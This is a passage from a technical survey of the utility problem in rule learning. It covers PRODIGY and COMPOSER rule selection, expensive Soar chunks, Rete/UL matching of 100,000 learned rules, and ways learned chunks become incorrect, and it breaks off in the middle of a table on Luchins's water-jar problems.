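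Gratch and DeJong tested whether nonrecursive explanations were enough. They kept PRODIGY's rule generator but replaced its utility measurements with a filter that accepted every nonrecursive rule and no others. This version performed worst in all three test domains. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, and in one domain a single nonrecursive rule caused most of the slowdown. The experiment does not contradict STATIC's results, because STATIC generates different rules. It does show that a rule's structure is not a reliable guide to its value, and that a system still has to measure how the rule performs.

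### Statistical tests for new rules

Measuring every possible combination of rules is impractical, and there is probably no efficient way to calculate the best one. In *Learning Effective Performance Systems*, a summary of his research, Russell Greiner considers programs that answer queries by working backwards through rules. If no rule is redundant, a known algorithm can find the most efficient order in which to try them, in time roughly proportional to their number. Greiner proved that redundant rules make the task NP-hard. Compiled rules are redundant because they only restate what the system could already derive.

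Greiner and Jurisica (1992), in *A Statistical Approach to Solving the EBL Utility Problem*, therefore pursued the more modest goal of a local optimum, a system that no single available change would improve. Their method, PALO, tries small changes to a system on sample problems and adopts a change when the evidence shows it is very likely to help. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and PALO produces a system whose expected performance is within ε of a local optimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

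COMPOSER, which Gratch and DeJong built on PRODIGY, is less strict and needs fewer examples. It tests the conditions of each new rule during planning but does not yet let the rule affect the search. Once the planner has solved the problem, COMPOSER works out which parts of the search the rule would have avoided. It then subtracts the time spent testing the rule's conditions from the time spent on those parts, which gives one measurement of the rule's utility for each problem.

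To decide when it has enough measurements, it compares their average, X, with their standard deviation, V. It makes a decision about the rule once the number of problems, n, satisfies

n > a²(V/X)²

where a depends on the confidence required and is about 1.64 for the 90 per cent that Gratch and DeJong used. If a rule saves an average of 10 milliseconds per problem with a standard deviation of 40, COMPOSER needs about 44 problems. If the average is 20 milliseconds with the same spread, it needs 11.

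When several rules pass the test with positive averages, COMPOSER adopts the one with the highest average. It then discards its measurements for the remaining candidates, because the new rule may have changed their value. Measuring again resolves the problem of the two rules that reject the same dead end. Once COMPOSER has adopted one of them, the planner stops exploring the dead end, so the other can no longer save any time. Its new measurements include only the time spent matching it, and COMPOSER eventually discards it.

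Gratch and DeJong compared the systems on Minton's robot domain and two others. Each system learned from 100 problems and then solved 100 more. For most systems, Gratch and DeJong averaged the results over eight trials. COMPOSER performed best in every domain. In one of them it did so by adopting no rules, while PRODIGY/EBL and all the versions that used the nonrecursive filter kept a rule that slowed them down. The comparison favours COMPOSER somewhat, because PRODIGY/EBL was already known to do badly in the two additional domains. Still, a system should adopt no rules if none of those available saves more time than it takes to use, and the other selection methods had no dependable way to detect this.

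PALO's stronger guarantee required many more training problems. Gratch and DeJong's version of it adopted no rules within the 100 training problems. They then allowed it up to 10,000 problems, and in one domain it eventually did better than COMPOSER. COMPOSER, however, cannot properly evaluate preference rules. A rejection rule only removes parts of a search that the planner has already carried out, but a preference rule can lead the planner to search parts it has never explored, where COMPOSER has no measurements. Gratch and DeJong turned off preference rules for every system in two of the three domains. PRODIGY/EBL was faster without them.

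Both methods still depend on the assumption that Lenat and colleagues had stated, that future problems will resemble past ones.

Holder and Chaudhry, in *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, questioned whether such elaborate tests were necessary. Their program kept every rule it learned and, when several applied, used the one that had succeeded most often. They tried it on a small language parser, an artificial set of family relationships and a blocks domain. In each case, solving test problems took the least work after fewer than five training problems, and further learning generally increased the work. This suggests that a system could simply stop learning early, but they had no theory to predict the best stopping point. To find it, a system has to keep checking its performance on a separate set of problems large enough to represent the domain.

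## Eight Soar tasks and the problem of expensive rules

PRODIGY could delete a rule that took more time than it saved, but Soar keeps every chunk it learns. Tambe and Newell (1988) reported in *Some Chunks Are Expensive* that a single chunk can take so long to match that it noticeably lengthens every step. Tambe and colleagues followed up in 1990 with measurements on eight tasks.

### Fewer steps, slower steps

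Tambe and colleagues separate two effects of learning. The cognitive effect is the number of actions the agent needs before learning divided by the number it needs afterwards, where an action is a single change that a rule makes. The computational effect is the time per action before learning divided by the time per action afterwards. Ideally the computational effect would be 1, meaning that learning had not slowed individual actions. The overall speedup in matching is the product of the two effects. For example, if an agent needs a tenth as many actions after learning but each takes twice as long, the effects are 10 and 0.5, and matching is five times faster.

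| Task | Chunks learned | Overall speedup | Cognitive effect | Computational effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-square | 5 | 0.25 | 6.59 | 0.04 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 0.32 | 5.21 | 0.06 |
| Grid | 14 | 0.85 | 13.54 | 0.06 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 0.99 | 6.53 | 0.15 |
| Farmer | 14 | 5.04 | 11.09 | 0.45 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 5.16 | 6.20 | 0.83 |
| Water jug | 11 | 5.22 | 9.13 | 0.57 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 10.27 | 11.59 | 0.89 |

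Every task needed far fewer actions after learning. In Syllogisms, where the agent draws conclusions from pairs of statements such as "all P are Q", ten chunks made matching ten times faster. In Magic-square, the agent fills a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. Five chunks cut the number of actions by a factor of 6.6, but each action took about 25 times as long, so matching took four times as long in total.

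Tambe and colleagues traced the slowdowns to the work needed to match individual chunks. The number of chunks does not explain the difference between tasks, since three chunks tripled the matching time in 2-Queens, while fourteen made Farmer five times faster.

They also point out that such chunks are rare. The four slow tasks were the only ones they found among several dozen in the history of the Soar project, although three more turned up later. But the problem can be worse than the table shows. They had to shrink all four tasks because Soar could not have solved the original versions after learning. That is why the queens task has only two queens, on a three-by-three board.

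### Why one rule can be so slow

To compare rules without depending on a particular computer, Tambe and colleagues count tokens, their word for partial matches. A token records which of a rule's conditions the matcher has satisfied so far, and with what values. The time per token is roughly constant, so the number of tokens is a reasonable estimate of the work of matching.

Their clearest example is a version of the Grid task. An agent at one point on a large square grid wants to reach another point four steps away, and working memory records which points are next to each other. Suppose that the agent has enough guidance to pick the right move each time. At each step the matcher finds the four neighbouring points, so the whole journey takes 16 tokens. From this journey, Soar learns a chunk with these conditions:

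- The agent is at x.
- x connects to y, y to z, z to w, and w to d.
- d is the goal.

If they hold, the chunk recommends moving to y. It is very general, since it works for any two points joined by a path of four steps. But to test it, the matcher has to find four values for y, then 16 combinations of y and z, then 64 combinations that include w, and finally 256 that include d. That makes

4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 tokens,

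over twenty times as many as the original journey took, and the agent has still only chosen its first move. Most of this work is redundant, because the 256 paths lead to just 25 different points. When an agent searches in a substate, it can use search-control rules to avoid bad paths and can stop when it finds a good one. The matcher has no such guidance and always finds every match.

More generally, if each of D conditions can match in B ways, the matcher generates B + B² + … + Bᴰ tokens. The number of conditions explained only a small part of the problem. Chunks in the slow tasks had 23.2 conditions on average, compared with 18.2 in the others. Changing the description of the Eight-puzzle to record directly whether each tile was in place reduced the average from 34 conditions to 22, but improved the computational effect only from 0.15 to 0.25.

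The more important factor was B, the branching. In Soar, it comes mainly from attributes with several values. If a state has three blocks, a condition matching "a block in this state" produces three tokens, and later conditions multiply them. A condition on an attribute with only one value adds no branching.

The order of the conditions also matters, because a condition that rules out many possibilities saves more work if it comes early. Soar orders conditions with a quick heuristic. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program that found the best order, though it could take up to an hour for a single rule. Using the best order improved the computational effect in the slow tasks by a factor of two to three, but those tasks were still much slower per action than before learning.

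No ordering can solve the problem in general. With multi-valued attributes, working memory and rules can both describe any network of connections, so matching a rule means finding a copy of its network inside the one in working memory. This is the subgraph isomorphism problem, which is NP-complete, so matching such rules is NP-hard. Adding processors does not remove the difficulty, since an exponential match can outgrow any fixed number of them.

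### One value per attribute

Tambe and colleagues wanted a guarantee that chunking would never slow Soar down. They rejected a filter that keeps a rule only if it saves more time than it takes to match, like the one Minton built for PRODIGY. A Soar agent cannot examine its own rules, so it could not filter them by reasoning, and they did not want to build in a fixed mechanism that the agent could not overrule. They had the same objection to a time limit on matching, which might cut off a rule just when the agent needed it to control an external device.

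Instead, they restricted what rules and working memory can express by allowing each attribute only one value, a scheme they call unique attributes. They also experimentally changed chunking to leave out some conditions on operator preferences that caused similar branching. With no branching, the matcher generates at most about one token per condition, so the time to match a chunk grows only linearly with its number of conditions. A chunk built from rules that obey the restriction also obeys it, so learning cannot reintroduce the problem. However, the bound does not limit the number of conditions, so a very long chunk could still be slow.

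On the grid, "connected" has up to four values for each point. The restricted version replaces it with four separate attributes for up, down, left and right. A journey that goes up, right, up and right then produces a chunk that tests for exactly that sequence and takes four tokens to match. This chunk applies only when the goal is two points up and two to the right, whereas the original chunk covers all 25 points. The agent needs 25 restricted chunks to cover the same points, but together they take 100 tokens instead of 340. The gap widens quickly with path length. By the paper's formulas, a general chunk for ten-step paths takes about 1.4 million tokens, while the 121 restricted chunks that replace it take 1,210 in total.

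Restricted chunks save work by checking one path to each point instead of all of them. If only one path leads to each destination, as in a branching tree, the general chunk does no redundant work. Covering every destination with restricted chunks then takes just as much work and requires a separate chunk for each one. Tambe and colleagues still prefer restricted chunks in this case because the work builds up gradually and an agent may only ever visit a small part of the tree, whereas the general chunk adds all the work after a single learning episode.

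They compared the two versions on the slow tasks, using a different implementation of Soar and measuring total running time:

| Task | Multi-valued: time before and after learning | Chunks | Unique: time before and after learning | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 28.7 s, 34.6 s | 11 | 26.7 s, 8.9 s | 86 |
| 2-Queens | 4.5 s, 13.5 s | 3 | 3.6 s, 0.4 s | 3 |
| Grid | 23.4 s, 12.7 s | 17 | 19.8 s, 3.1 s | 142 |
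| Magic-square | 13.9 s, 18.7 s | 5 | 12.6 s, 2.7 s | 5 |

The restricted version was faster after learning in every case. In two of the tasks it needed many more chunks, and the researchers chose extra training problems by hand until it covered the same situations as the general version. This comparison leaves out the time an agent would spend acquiring those chunks on its own, so they also ran both versions on 20 random Eight-puzzle problems with learning on throughout. The restricted version made more decisions but finished every problem sooner.

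An appendix to the paper estimates how much generality remains in the Eight-puzzle. In simplified form, there would be five chunks with multi-valued attributes and 60 with unique ones. The paper puts the number of chunks with no generalization at 8 million, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip, since the formula beside it comes to about 322 billion. With either figure, the restriction to unique attributes gives up only a small part of the generality that chunking achieves.

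It also makes programming harder. A programmer can no longer put three blocks in a state as an unordered set, and has to link them in a list or some other structure that the agent works through one item at a time. Converting R1-Soar, the computer-configuration program with about 450 rules, took two days. But R1-Soar was an easy case, because it used just four unordered sets and had never formed expensive chunks.

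Soar never made the restriction compulsory. An example in the current Soar manual gives a single state four values for the attribute "thing". According to the manual's chapter on chunking, Soar places conditions on attributes with several values late in a rule when it can, which reduces the number of partial matches but sets no upper limit on it. The Soar project's design advice warns programmers that rules with many conditions can noticeably slow an agent down.

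### What a learned rule leaves out

Kim and Rosenbloom (1993), in *Constraining Learning with Search Control*, instead compared the computation needed to match a rule with the computation needed for the reasoning that produced it. On the grid, the agent followed one path but the chunk searches them all, so learning must have removed something that limited the original search.

When Soar builds a chunk, it normally leaves out the search-control rules that ranked one operator above another. PRODIGY likewise leaves out preference rules. The justification is that these rules affect how quickly the agent finds an answer, not whether the answer is correct. Without them, a chunk applies in more situations, but the matcher has to search all the paths that the search-control rules had let the agent skip.

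In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom later split the learning process into stages and counted the tokens at each one. For this analysis they replaced chunking with a more standard version of explanation-based learning, and found two further losses.

A learned rule can take more work to match than the original reasoning because it doesn't merge duplicate results. Working memory stores each fact only once, so if six two-step paths lead to four points, the original reasoning records four facts and continues from those. A single rule has no intermediate facts, so the matcher has to continue from all six paths. On a short grid problem that originally took 16 tokens, removing search control raised the count to 20, and removing the intermediate facts raised it to 22.

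A learned rule also loses the structure of the reasoning. Suppose one rule finds five two-step chains starting from A, another finds four chains of a different kind, and a third combines their results. The first two rules generate 10 and 8 tokens. The third generates 5 for the first set of results and 20 for the combinations, for a total of 43. A learned rule puts all four original conditions in a single sequence, so the matcher starts combining the two kinds of chain before it has finished both. This generates 48 tokens even with the conditions in the best order, and 64 with them in a poor order.

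This loss can cancel the benefit of keeping the search control. Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) tested rules that included search control on twelve Grid problems. The average time was 0.46 seconds without learning, 1.42 seconds with rules in the usual flat form, and 0.34 seconds with rules that also preserved the structure of the reasoning.

The complete method corrects all three losses by including the search-control rules in the explanation, merging partial matches that would have produced the same fact, and keeping the conditions in nested groups that correspond to the original rules. Standard Rete cannot match nested conditions, so Kim and Rosenbloom had to extend it.

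They proved that matching a learned rule, in the situation where the agent learned it, never takes more tokens than the original reasoning did. In outline, each group of conditions in the learned rule corresponds to one rule that fired during that reasoning, and each condition matches the same facts as before or fewer, so no group can generate more tokens than the rule it came from.

The timings agreed with the proof. For paths of six steps, the Grid task took eight times as long with standard learned rules as without learning, and for paths of seven steps it took roughly eighty times as long. With the new rules, it took less than half as long as without learning. In a task with four queens, the standard method ran out of memory while learning, after one rule had generated more than eight million tokens. The new method made that task three to four times faster.

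This guarantee is weaker than the one from unique attributes, because it is relative. If the original rules require exponential matching, the learned rule may too. It also covers each rule separately, so it does not limit the total time needed to match a large number of rules that are each quick to match. And if a rule fires in a new situation, the agent might have solved that problem faster without it.

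Random choices are another difficulty. When an agent picks at random among options it considers equally good, there is no search-control rule to include in the explanation. In their 1993 experiments, Kim and Rosenbloom replaced random choice with a fixed order, such as up, down, left and right. The learned rules then matched quickly but covered only the path the agent had followed. On the grid, they were no more general than chunks with unique attributes, and the agent needed just as many. The new method did better on the Eight-puzzle, where it needed fewer rules. It also let programmers use multi-valued attributes, which may be its main practical advantage. However, the nested rules are harder for people to read.

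Current versions of Soar can include search-control knowledge in chunks, but the option is off by default. The manual recommends it for a different purpose, to keep chunks correct when an agent's preferences affect which result it reaches.

### CORGI

Rules that take a lot of computation to match are still a problem for programs that learn. *CORGI* (Weitekamp, 2025) describes agents that people teach by example. These agents often generalize by comparing two rules, keeping what they have in common and replacing the differences with variables. If the two rules are unrelated, little remains to restrict the variables, and the resulting rule can match in an enormous number of ways.

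An extreme case is a rule that accepts any five of 100 objects. It has 100⁵, or ten billion, matches. Rete stores them all, which takes 400 gigabytes at 40 bytes per match. A human programmer could split the rule into five smaller ones that each choose one object, but an agent that writes its own rules may lack the knowledge to do so.

CORGI is a matching algorithm that avoids storing combinations. It works in two passes:

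1. For each condition that relates two variables, it makes a table of which pairs of objects satisfy the condition. It passes on only a list of the objects that are still possible for each variable.
2. To produce a match, it chooses an object for the last variable and uses the tables to find compatible objects for the earlier ones. It looks for another match only when the program asks for one.

With N objects in working memory, a table has at most N² entries. Weitekamp states that updating the tables and finding one match for a rule with K variables takes time proportional to KN² if the number of conditions per variable is limited. Listing every match can still take exponential time.

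But the quadratic bound for finding one match cannot hold for every rule unless P = NP. A rule could have a variable for each region of a map and a condition that neighbouring regions have different colours. If working memory contains three colours, finding a single match means colouring the map with three colours, which is NP-hard. CORGI's tables compare objects only in pairs, and each pair of choices may look possible even when no complete match exists, so the algorithm may have to go back and try other choices many times. This does not happen if the relations between variables form a chain or a tree, and it should be rare when the conditions are loose, as they are in the rules that Weitekamp was most concerned about.

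Weitekamp tested CORGI against two systems that use Rete: Soar 9.6.4 and OPS5, an older production system. The rule had to find an employee with a project and between one and five more junior colleagues in other cities to whom that employee could send a valentine. Working memory contained 50 objects. With one colleague, both older systems took about 3 milliseconds. With three, OPS5 took 2 seconds and Soar took 665 seconds. With four, OPS5 ran out of memory, and Weitekamp stopped Soar after ten hours. CORGI took 2 milliseconds or less in every case, even with five colleagues.

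Weitekamp designed this task to expose Rete's weakness, and measured only the first round of matching, before any facts had changed. The comparison also favours CORGI because it can stop at one match, while Soar has to find them all because it fires every match of every rule. One match is enough for a system that fires one rule at a time, as ACT-R does, but Soar would have to change how it uses its rules to get the same benefit. Weitekamp reports that the rules learned by the teachable agents usually have more variables but tighter conditions, and that CORGI typically matches them even faster, but gives no timings.

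## Learning a hundred thousand rules

A system can also slow down because it has so many rules, even if each one is quick to match. Researchers call this the average growth effect. Neither unique attributes nor Kim and Rosenbloom's nested rules prevent it. In 1992, Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell described a strong view in machine learning that the utility problem ruled out learning more and more rules. They examined this view by letting one Soar agent keep everything it learned.

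### Ten thousand rules in Dispatcher-Soar

The agent, Dispatcher-Soar, delivers messages within an organization. A request might be to send a message to everyone involved in marketing for project two, and the agent has to query an external database to identify them and learn who can pass messages to whom. It can look for one person in contact with the whole group, write to each recipient separately, or divide the group (by region, for instance) and handle each part in turn. The researchers had built it to study how an agent could use databases, not to test matching.

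Dispatcher-Soar started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 chunks, about one for every six decision cycles, while solving 200 randomly generated problems about an organization of 61 people. Roughly 30 per cent of these chunks chose between delivery methods, 32 per cent helped carry out operators, and 38 per cent stored answers from the database. The agent solved 42 of the problems without consulting the database.

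The researchers measured the benefit by testing versions of the agent with different amounts of experience on ten problems kept out of training. After training on all 200 problems, the agent needed one-seventh as many decision cycles as before training. Chunks from the early problems helped most, but later ones still helped.

Only 10.3 per cent of the chunks fired in a later problem. Doorenbos and colleagues considered this reasonable. The agent learned some chunks too late to have much chance of reusing them. Others became unnecessary because a chunk for a larger part of the task fired first, so the smaller subproblem never came up again. For this reason, 55 chunks from one kind of subproblem never fired. Still, an agent that keeps every chunk has to match many rules that it rarely or never uses.

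The number of partial matches per decision cycle did not increase as the chunks accumulated, but the time per cycle did. It was initially 1.28 seconds and rose by 0.47 seconds, or 37 per cent of the initial time, for every 10,000 chunks. This increase is small compared with the sevenfold reduction in cycles, but if it continued at the same rate it would eventually cancel the saving. The researchers could not tell whether matching, building chunks or something else took the extra time.

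### Why Rete slowed down

*Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) reported that a later run of Dispatcher-Soar learned 113,938 rules, more than any AI system had learned before. Doorenbos's 1995 thesis covers seven Soar agents that each learned more than 100,000 rules. In all seven, matching time with standard Rete grew roughly in proportion to the number of rules.

Earlier studies had suggested otherwise, because a change to working memory in hand-written programs typically affected only 20 to 30 rules, whether the program had a few hundred rules or a few thousand, and Rete does no work for the others. Doorenbos attributes this to programmers splitting a task into small subproblems and writing a few rules for each. Chunking instead produces many rules that test the same general facts about the current problem, or the same features of it. In agents with 100,000 rules each, an average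 change affected on the order of 10,000 rules.

Rete handles part of this load by sharing parts of its network between rules that begin with the same conditions. At 100,000 rules, this sharing reduced the number of partial matches by a factor of about 450 to 1,000. But once the rules' conditions differ, each rule needs its own part of the network from that point on.

Doorenbos explains the consequence with a simplified version of SCA-Fixed, an agent that learns to classify objects. Suppose each object has six features with ten possible values each, and the agent has a rule for each of the million combinations. If all the rules test the features in the same order, the network is a tree that branches ten ways at each level. Each branch begins with a join, where Rete combines partial matches for the earlier conditions with facts that satisfy the next one. When the agent already has all the facts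 about an object, the matches follow a single path down the tree, and Rete activates only 61 joins.

Now suppose the agent adds the fact that the sixth feature has the value 2. A hundred thousand rules test for this, each with its own join at the bottom of the tree, and standard Rete activates all of these joins. 99,999 of them have no partial match to combine with the new fact, because the object's other features have the wrong values. Doorenbos calls these null activations. Each takes only a handful of processor instructions, but their number grows with the number of rules. Testing the sixth feature earlier would not help, because some other feature would then be at the bottom.

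Averaged over the seven agents, each change to working memory caused about 14 useful activations and 6,300 null ones, which create no partial matches. This probably explains the 1992 puzzle, because the researchers had measured matching by counting partial matches, and most of the additional work produced none.

### Right and left unlinking

Doorenbos's remedy is to disconnect a join while it cannot produce a match. A join compares partial matches on its left with facts on its right. Under right unlinking, if a join has no partial matches, Rete removes it from the list of joins that new facts activate. Once a partial match reaches the join, Rete puts the join back on the list and compares the partial match with the stored facts. The algorithm still finds the same matches, but it spends no time on disconnected joins. In the example, the new fact activates one join instead of 100,000.

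Right unlinking let Dispatcher-Soar pass 100,000 rules without a significant slowdown, but it did not do the same for Assembler, a simulation of a person inserting components into circuit boards. Doorenbos (1994) reports in *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* that Assembler was becoming very slow by 35,000 rules. Its rules share their first few conditions, and then each tests for a particular slot on a particular board. Whenever the shared conditions hold, Rete passes the partial match to a separate join for every slot in the rules, although the agent deals with only a few slots at a time. Left unlinking prevents this by not passing partial matches to a join when no fact satisfies its next condition.

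The two methods interfere when a join has neither partial matches nor facts. If Rete disconnected both sides, the join's rules could never fire again, so Rete has to leave one side connected and risk a null activation. Doorenbos leaves the join connected to whichever side became empty first. This needs no extra bookkeeping, because Rete already disconnected the other side when the first became empty.

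Doorenbos proved that no other way of combining the two methods causes fewer null activations, except possibly one fewer when a join is new. Suppose a join has no facts, loses its last partial match, and then receives a fact. The loss causes a null activation if the join was connected on the left, and the new fact causes one if it was connected on the right. One null activation is therefore unavoidable, and his scheme causes exactly one. The same reasoning applies with left and right exchanged.

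Doorenbos named the combined algorithm Rete/UL. In the worst case, null activations still multiply the total number of activations by 1 + ½√n, where n is the number of joins. For a million joins, that is a factor of 501, compared with about a million for standard Rete. In practice, the seven agents averaged about one null activation for every two changes to working memory.

### Results for the seven agents

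With 100,000 rules, Rete/UL was 44 to 225 times as fast at matching as standard Rete, depending on the agent. To find out whether learning saved time overall, Doorenbos had each agent solve a set of test problems before and after it learned its rules. In the table, a speedup below 1 means learning made the agent slower.

| Agent | Task | Reduction in decision cycles | Speedup with standard Rete | Speedup with Rete/UL |
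|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | Assembling circuit boards | 21.97 | 0.49 | 4.33 |
| Dispatcher-Soar | Delivering messages | 5.97 | 0.72 | 3.40 |
| Merle | Scheduling a windshield factory | 1.77 | 0.09 | 1.54 |
| Sched | Scheduling jobs on two machines | 2.32 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| SCA-Fixed | Classifying objects | 2.26 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| SCA-Random | Classifying objects | 1.22 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Radar | Classifying aircraft | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

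With standard Rete, learning slowed every agent. After learning, SCA-Fixed needed fewer than half as many decision cycles but took 49 times as long. With Rete/UL, learning saved time in the top four agents, the ones that learn in order to work faster. Assembler's test used boards it had assembled during training, so its result applies only to repeated work.

The other three agents learn in order to classify more accurately, so a modest slowdown may be acceptable. But Radar took almost five times as long after learning. Better matching could not have recovered most of that time, because matching accounted for only 11 per cent of it.

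SCA-Random was the only agent whose matching time still grew in proportion to its number of rules. It considers features in a new random order for each training example, whereas SCA-Fixed always uses the same order. SCA-Random's rules therefore test many different combinations of features, and a single object can partly match a great many rules. Unlinking cannot remove this work because the activations involved do find partial matches. Doorenbos roughly estimated that doubling the matching time would take another 350,000 rules for SCA-Random and more than eight million for each of the other agents.

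Doorenbos also gave SCA-Fixed extra training examples until it had learned over a million rules, and its match time did not increase significantly. This was a favourable test, because SCA-Fixed's rules are so regular that only a small part of the network is active at any time. All seven agents ran on Soar, and the thesis's only result from outside Soar is an informal report that a generalized form of unlinking made a system with just seven rules about five times faster.

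### Whether storing everything must fail

Francis and Ram's argument that a planner will eventually become slower than it was before learning assumes that the planner checks its rules one after another. PRODIGY did this, but Rete/UL does not, and in six of the seven agents matching time no longer grew in proportion to the number of rules. The claim that a system must discard some of what it learns to avoid slowing down is therefore not true in general. Some of the earlier evidence for it also reflected the matching algorithms that researchers used. When Doorenbos and Manuela Veloso changed PRODIGY's matcher so that rules could share conditions, the matcher became up to twice as fast, and in one case this was enough to avoid an overall slowdown.

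Faster matching would also let a filter like PRODIGY's keep more rules, because a rule could fire less often and still save more time than it takes to match.

But matching is not guaranteed to stay fast. Suppose each of 100,000 rules recommends something unless a particular lottery number, different for each rule, wins today. At least 99,999 of the rules match every day, and any matcher has to report them all. Doorenbos conjectured that no algorithm can guarantee efficient matching even for rules that only test whether certain symbols are present. Memory is also a limit, because the networks for 100,000 rules had between 0.9 and 4.5 million nodes in their joining parts alone, and unlinking does not make them smaller.

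Unlinking also doesn't help with a single rule that is slow to match, such as the general chunk for four-step paths on a grid. That chunk's partial matches all really exist, so Rete/UL would generate every one. An agent that learns many such rules needs a matcher that can handle large numbers of them and a limit on the computation needed to match each one.

Faster matching with Rete/UL also does not correct bad rules. When Sched is unsure which job to schedule next, it asks a human supervisor, then guesses which features of the situation explain the advice and stores them for later use. If the guess is wrong, the resulting rule can lead Sched to make poor choices in similar situations.

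## When the rule and the reasoning disagree

Sched's poor rules start with a wrong guess, which its chunks preserve. A chunk can also be wrong when the reasoning behind it was sound, because it leaves out something the reasoning depended on. The Soar manual's test of a correct chunk distinguishes these cases by requiring the agent's own reasoning to produce exactly the same result without the chunk.

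The test compares a rule with the reasoning it replaced, so a chunk that repeats a mistake in that reasoning passes. The Eight Puzzle chunk that gives a high score to any move that puts a tile in place is correct in this sense, even when the move leads away from the solution. An overgeneral chunk fails because it fires in situations where the original reasoning would not have taken place. A chunk can also fail by firing in the right situations but producing a different result from the original reasoning.

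Soar cannot yet run this test by itself. The reference page *chunk*, which covers the command that controls learning, describes a tool that would do so. When a chunk matched, the tool would hold it back and wait for the agent to reason its way to a duplicate. It would record how much time the chunk would have saved, and flag the chunk if no impasse occurred or no duplicate appeared. The developers have not implemented the tool, so for now they rely on knowing how incorrect chunks arise.

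### What backtracing misses

Backtracing follows the rules that fired, from a result back to the facts that existed before the impasse. If something affected the result in any other way, the chunk leaves it out.

Suppose a robot has to get to the ground floor and no rule proposes a way. In the substate it considers the lift and the stairs, and one of its rules prefers the stairs if the fire alarm is ringing. The alarm is ringing, so the robot chooses the stairs and returns a proposal to take them. Soar does not normally trace the rule that ranked the two options, so the chunk proposes the stairs whenever the robot needs to reach the ground floor, even when the alarm is silent.

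The programmer could have avoided this by writing a rule that prohibits the lift during an alarm, since Soar always traces prohibitions. The manual also describes a case that is harder to spot, in which a programmer ranks an operator as worst so that the agent tries it last. The operator's result may depend on the others having gone first, but the chunk doesn't record that order.

Turning chunking off does not entirely remove the problem. Soar then builds temporary rules to decide how long a result should last, and these rules leave out the same preferences. The proposal to take the stairs could therefore remain after the alarm stops.

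A chunk can also omit a condition when the reasoning depended on a fact being absent. For example, a robot that handles boxes might have two rules in a substate. One marks a box as fragile if it contains glass, and the other selects the metal clamp if the box has no such mark. When the robot learns from a box of books, no rule fires to make the mark absent, so Soar has nothing to trace, and the chunk recommends the clamp for any box. If the next box contains glass, the chunk fires before the robot can mark it as fragile. If the mark had belonged to the superstate, the chunk could have included the condition that the box is not marked fragile. The manual therefore advises programmers to put such facts in the superstate, although this produces more chunks.

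Exhaustive search also relies on an absence. Suppose a caretaker robot checks every room for people. When it has no rooms left to check, it reaches a further impasse, which triggers a rule that marks the building as empty. This conclusion doesn't depend on any fact in the superstate, so a chunk for it would have no conditions, and Soar rejects the chunk. But the conclusion remains in working memory. If the robot then combines it with the fact that the front door is open and decides to lock up, the chunk for that decision has the open door as its only condition. The next time the door is open, the robot locks it without checking the rooms.

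Random choices break the test more directly, because an agent that picked one of two equally good hiding places may pick the other when it reasons again.

The last of these problems produces a rule that is incorrect but not overgeneral. Suppose three people are waiting for a lift. For each of them, a rule in the substate adds the fact that somebody is waiting. Working memory stores a fact only once, so the three firings leave one fact, and the agent creates one request for a lift. The chunk skips this intermediate fact and creates a request for each waiting person, so it matches three times and creates three requests. Kim and Rosenbloom had found that losing such intermediate facts makes a learned rule slower to match, but here the loss changes what the agent does.

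### Recalled facts that change

A Soar agent can also reason from its long-term memory of general facts and past experiences. Suppose it is half past five and an agent has a book to return. It recalls that the library closes at six and decides to go now. Because the agent recalled the closing time directly into the substate, Soar treats that fact as part of the reasoning and omits it from the chunk. The chunk therefore sends the agent to the library whenever the agent has a book to return and the time is half past five. If the library later starts closing at five, the chunk will still send the agent there at half past five, even after the agent has updated its memory.

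This chunk would have passed the correctness test on the day Soar made it. It fails now because the agent's knowledge has changed, and Soar does not recheck chunks that depended on the old fact. If the agent had retrieved the closing time into a higher state, the chunk would include that fact as a condition and would stop matching once the fact changed.

Even then, the chunk would not capture why the agent recalled that particular fact. Soar may retrieve a memory because it is the most active at the time. On another occasion, a different memory might be more active and lead the agent to a different answer, but the chunk cannot test for that difference.

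Some programmers use this omission deliberately. If an agent learns a task from spoken instructions, a chunk that required the instructions to be in working memory would be useless, because someone would have to repeat them every time. The agent can instead store the instructions in long-term memory and recall them in the substate, so that the chunk's conditions do not include them. To keep the chunk from becoming overgeneral, the programmer has to make the substate rules also test the features of the situation that the instructions refer to.

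### Which errors Soar blocks

According to the Soar manual, nearly all of these problems are detectable in theory, but version 9.6.0 has only one optional filter against them.

| Source of the error | What Soar does about it |
|---|---|
| Preferences between operators | Allows the chunk, but has an option that traces the relevant preferences |
| Absence of a fact in the substate | Allows the chunk and counts it in its statistics; the optional filter rejects it |
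| Random choice | Rejects the chunk according to the manual, allows it according to the command reference |
| Exhaustive search | Rejects the chunk if the programmer's rule tests for a special marker |
| Several causes merged into one fact | Allows the chunk |
| Recalled knowledge | Allows the chunk and counts it in its statistics |

The filter for absent facts is off by default because many of the chunks it would block are harmless, and in some agents it would prevent all learning. The option to trace preferences slows the agent down and makes its chunks more specific. The special marker for exhaustive search also blocks any later chunk that relies on the same conclusion, so the caretaker robot would not learn to lock up too early. The manual calls this solution "a bit of a hack", and the marker works only if the programmer remembers to use it.

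The Soar manual and the Soar command reference contradict each other on random choices. According to the manual, Soar flags any operator it selected at random and discards a chunk if it meets this flag while backtracing. The command reference lists a filter for the same situation among those "not yet enabled". A developer whose agent makes random choices would be wise to check what it learns.

### Luchins's water jars

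A compiled rule can also supply an answer that works and so keep the agent from finding a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated something similar in people in 1942. He asked them to measure out a certain amount of water using three unmarked jars of known sizes. For example, to get 100 units from jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, they could fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. If the jars hold A, B and C, this leaves B − A − 2C in the second jar.

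That method solves all five practice problems. The problems that follow test whether people notice a shorter one:

| Stage | A, B, C | Target | Long method | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First practice problem | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 | None |
| First test pair | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 6 | 23 − 3 |
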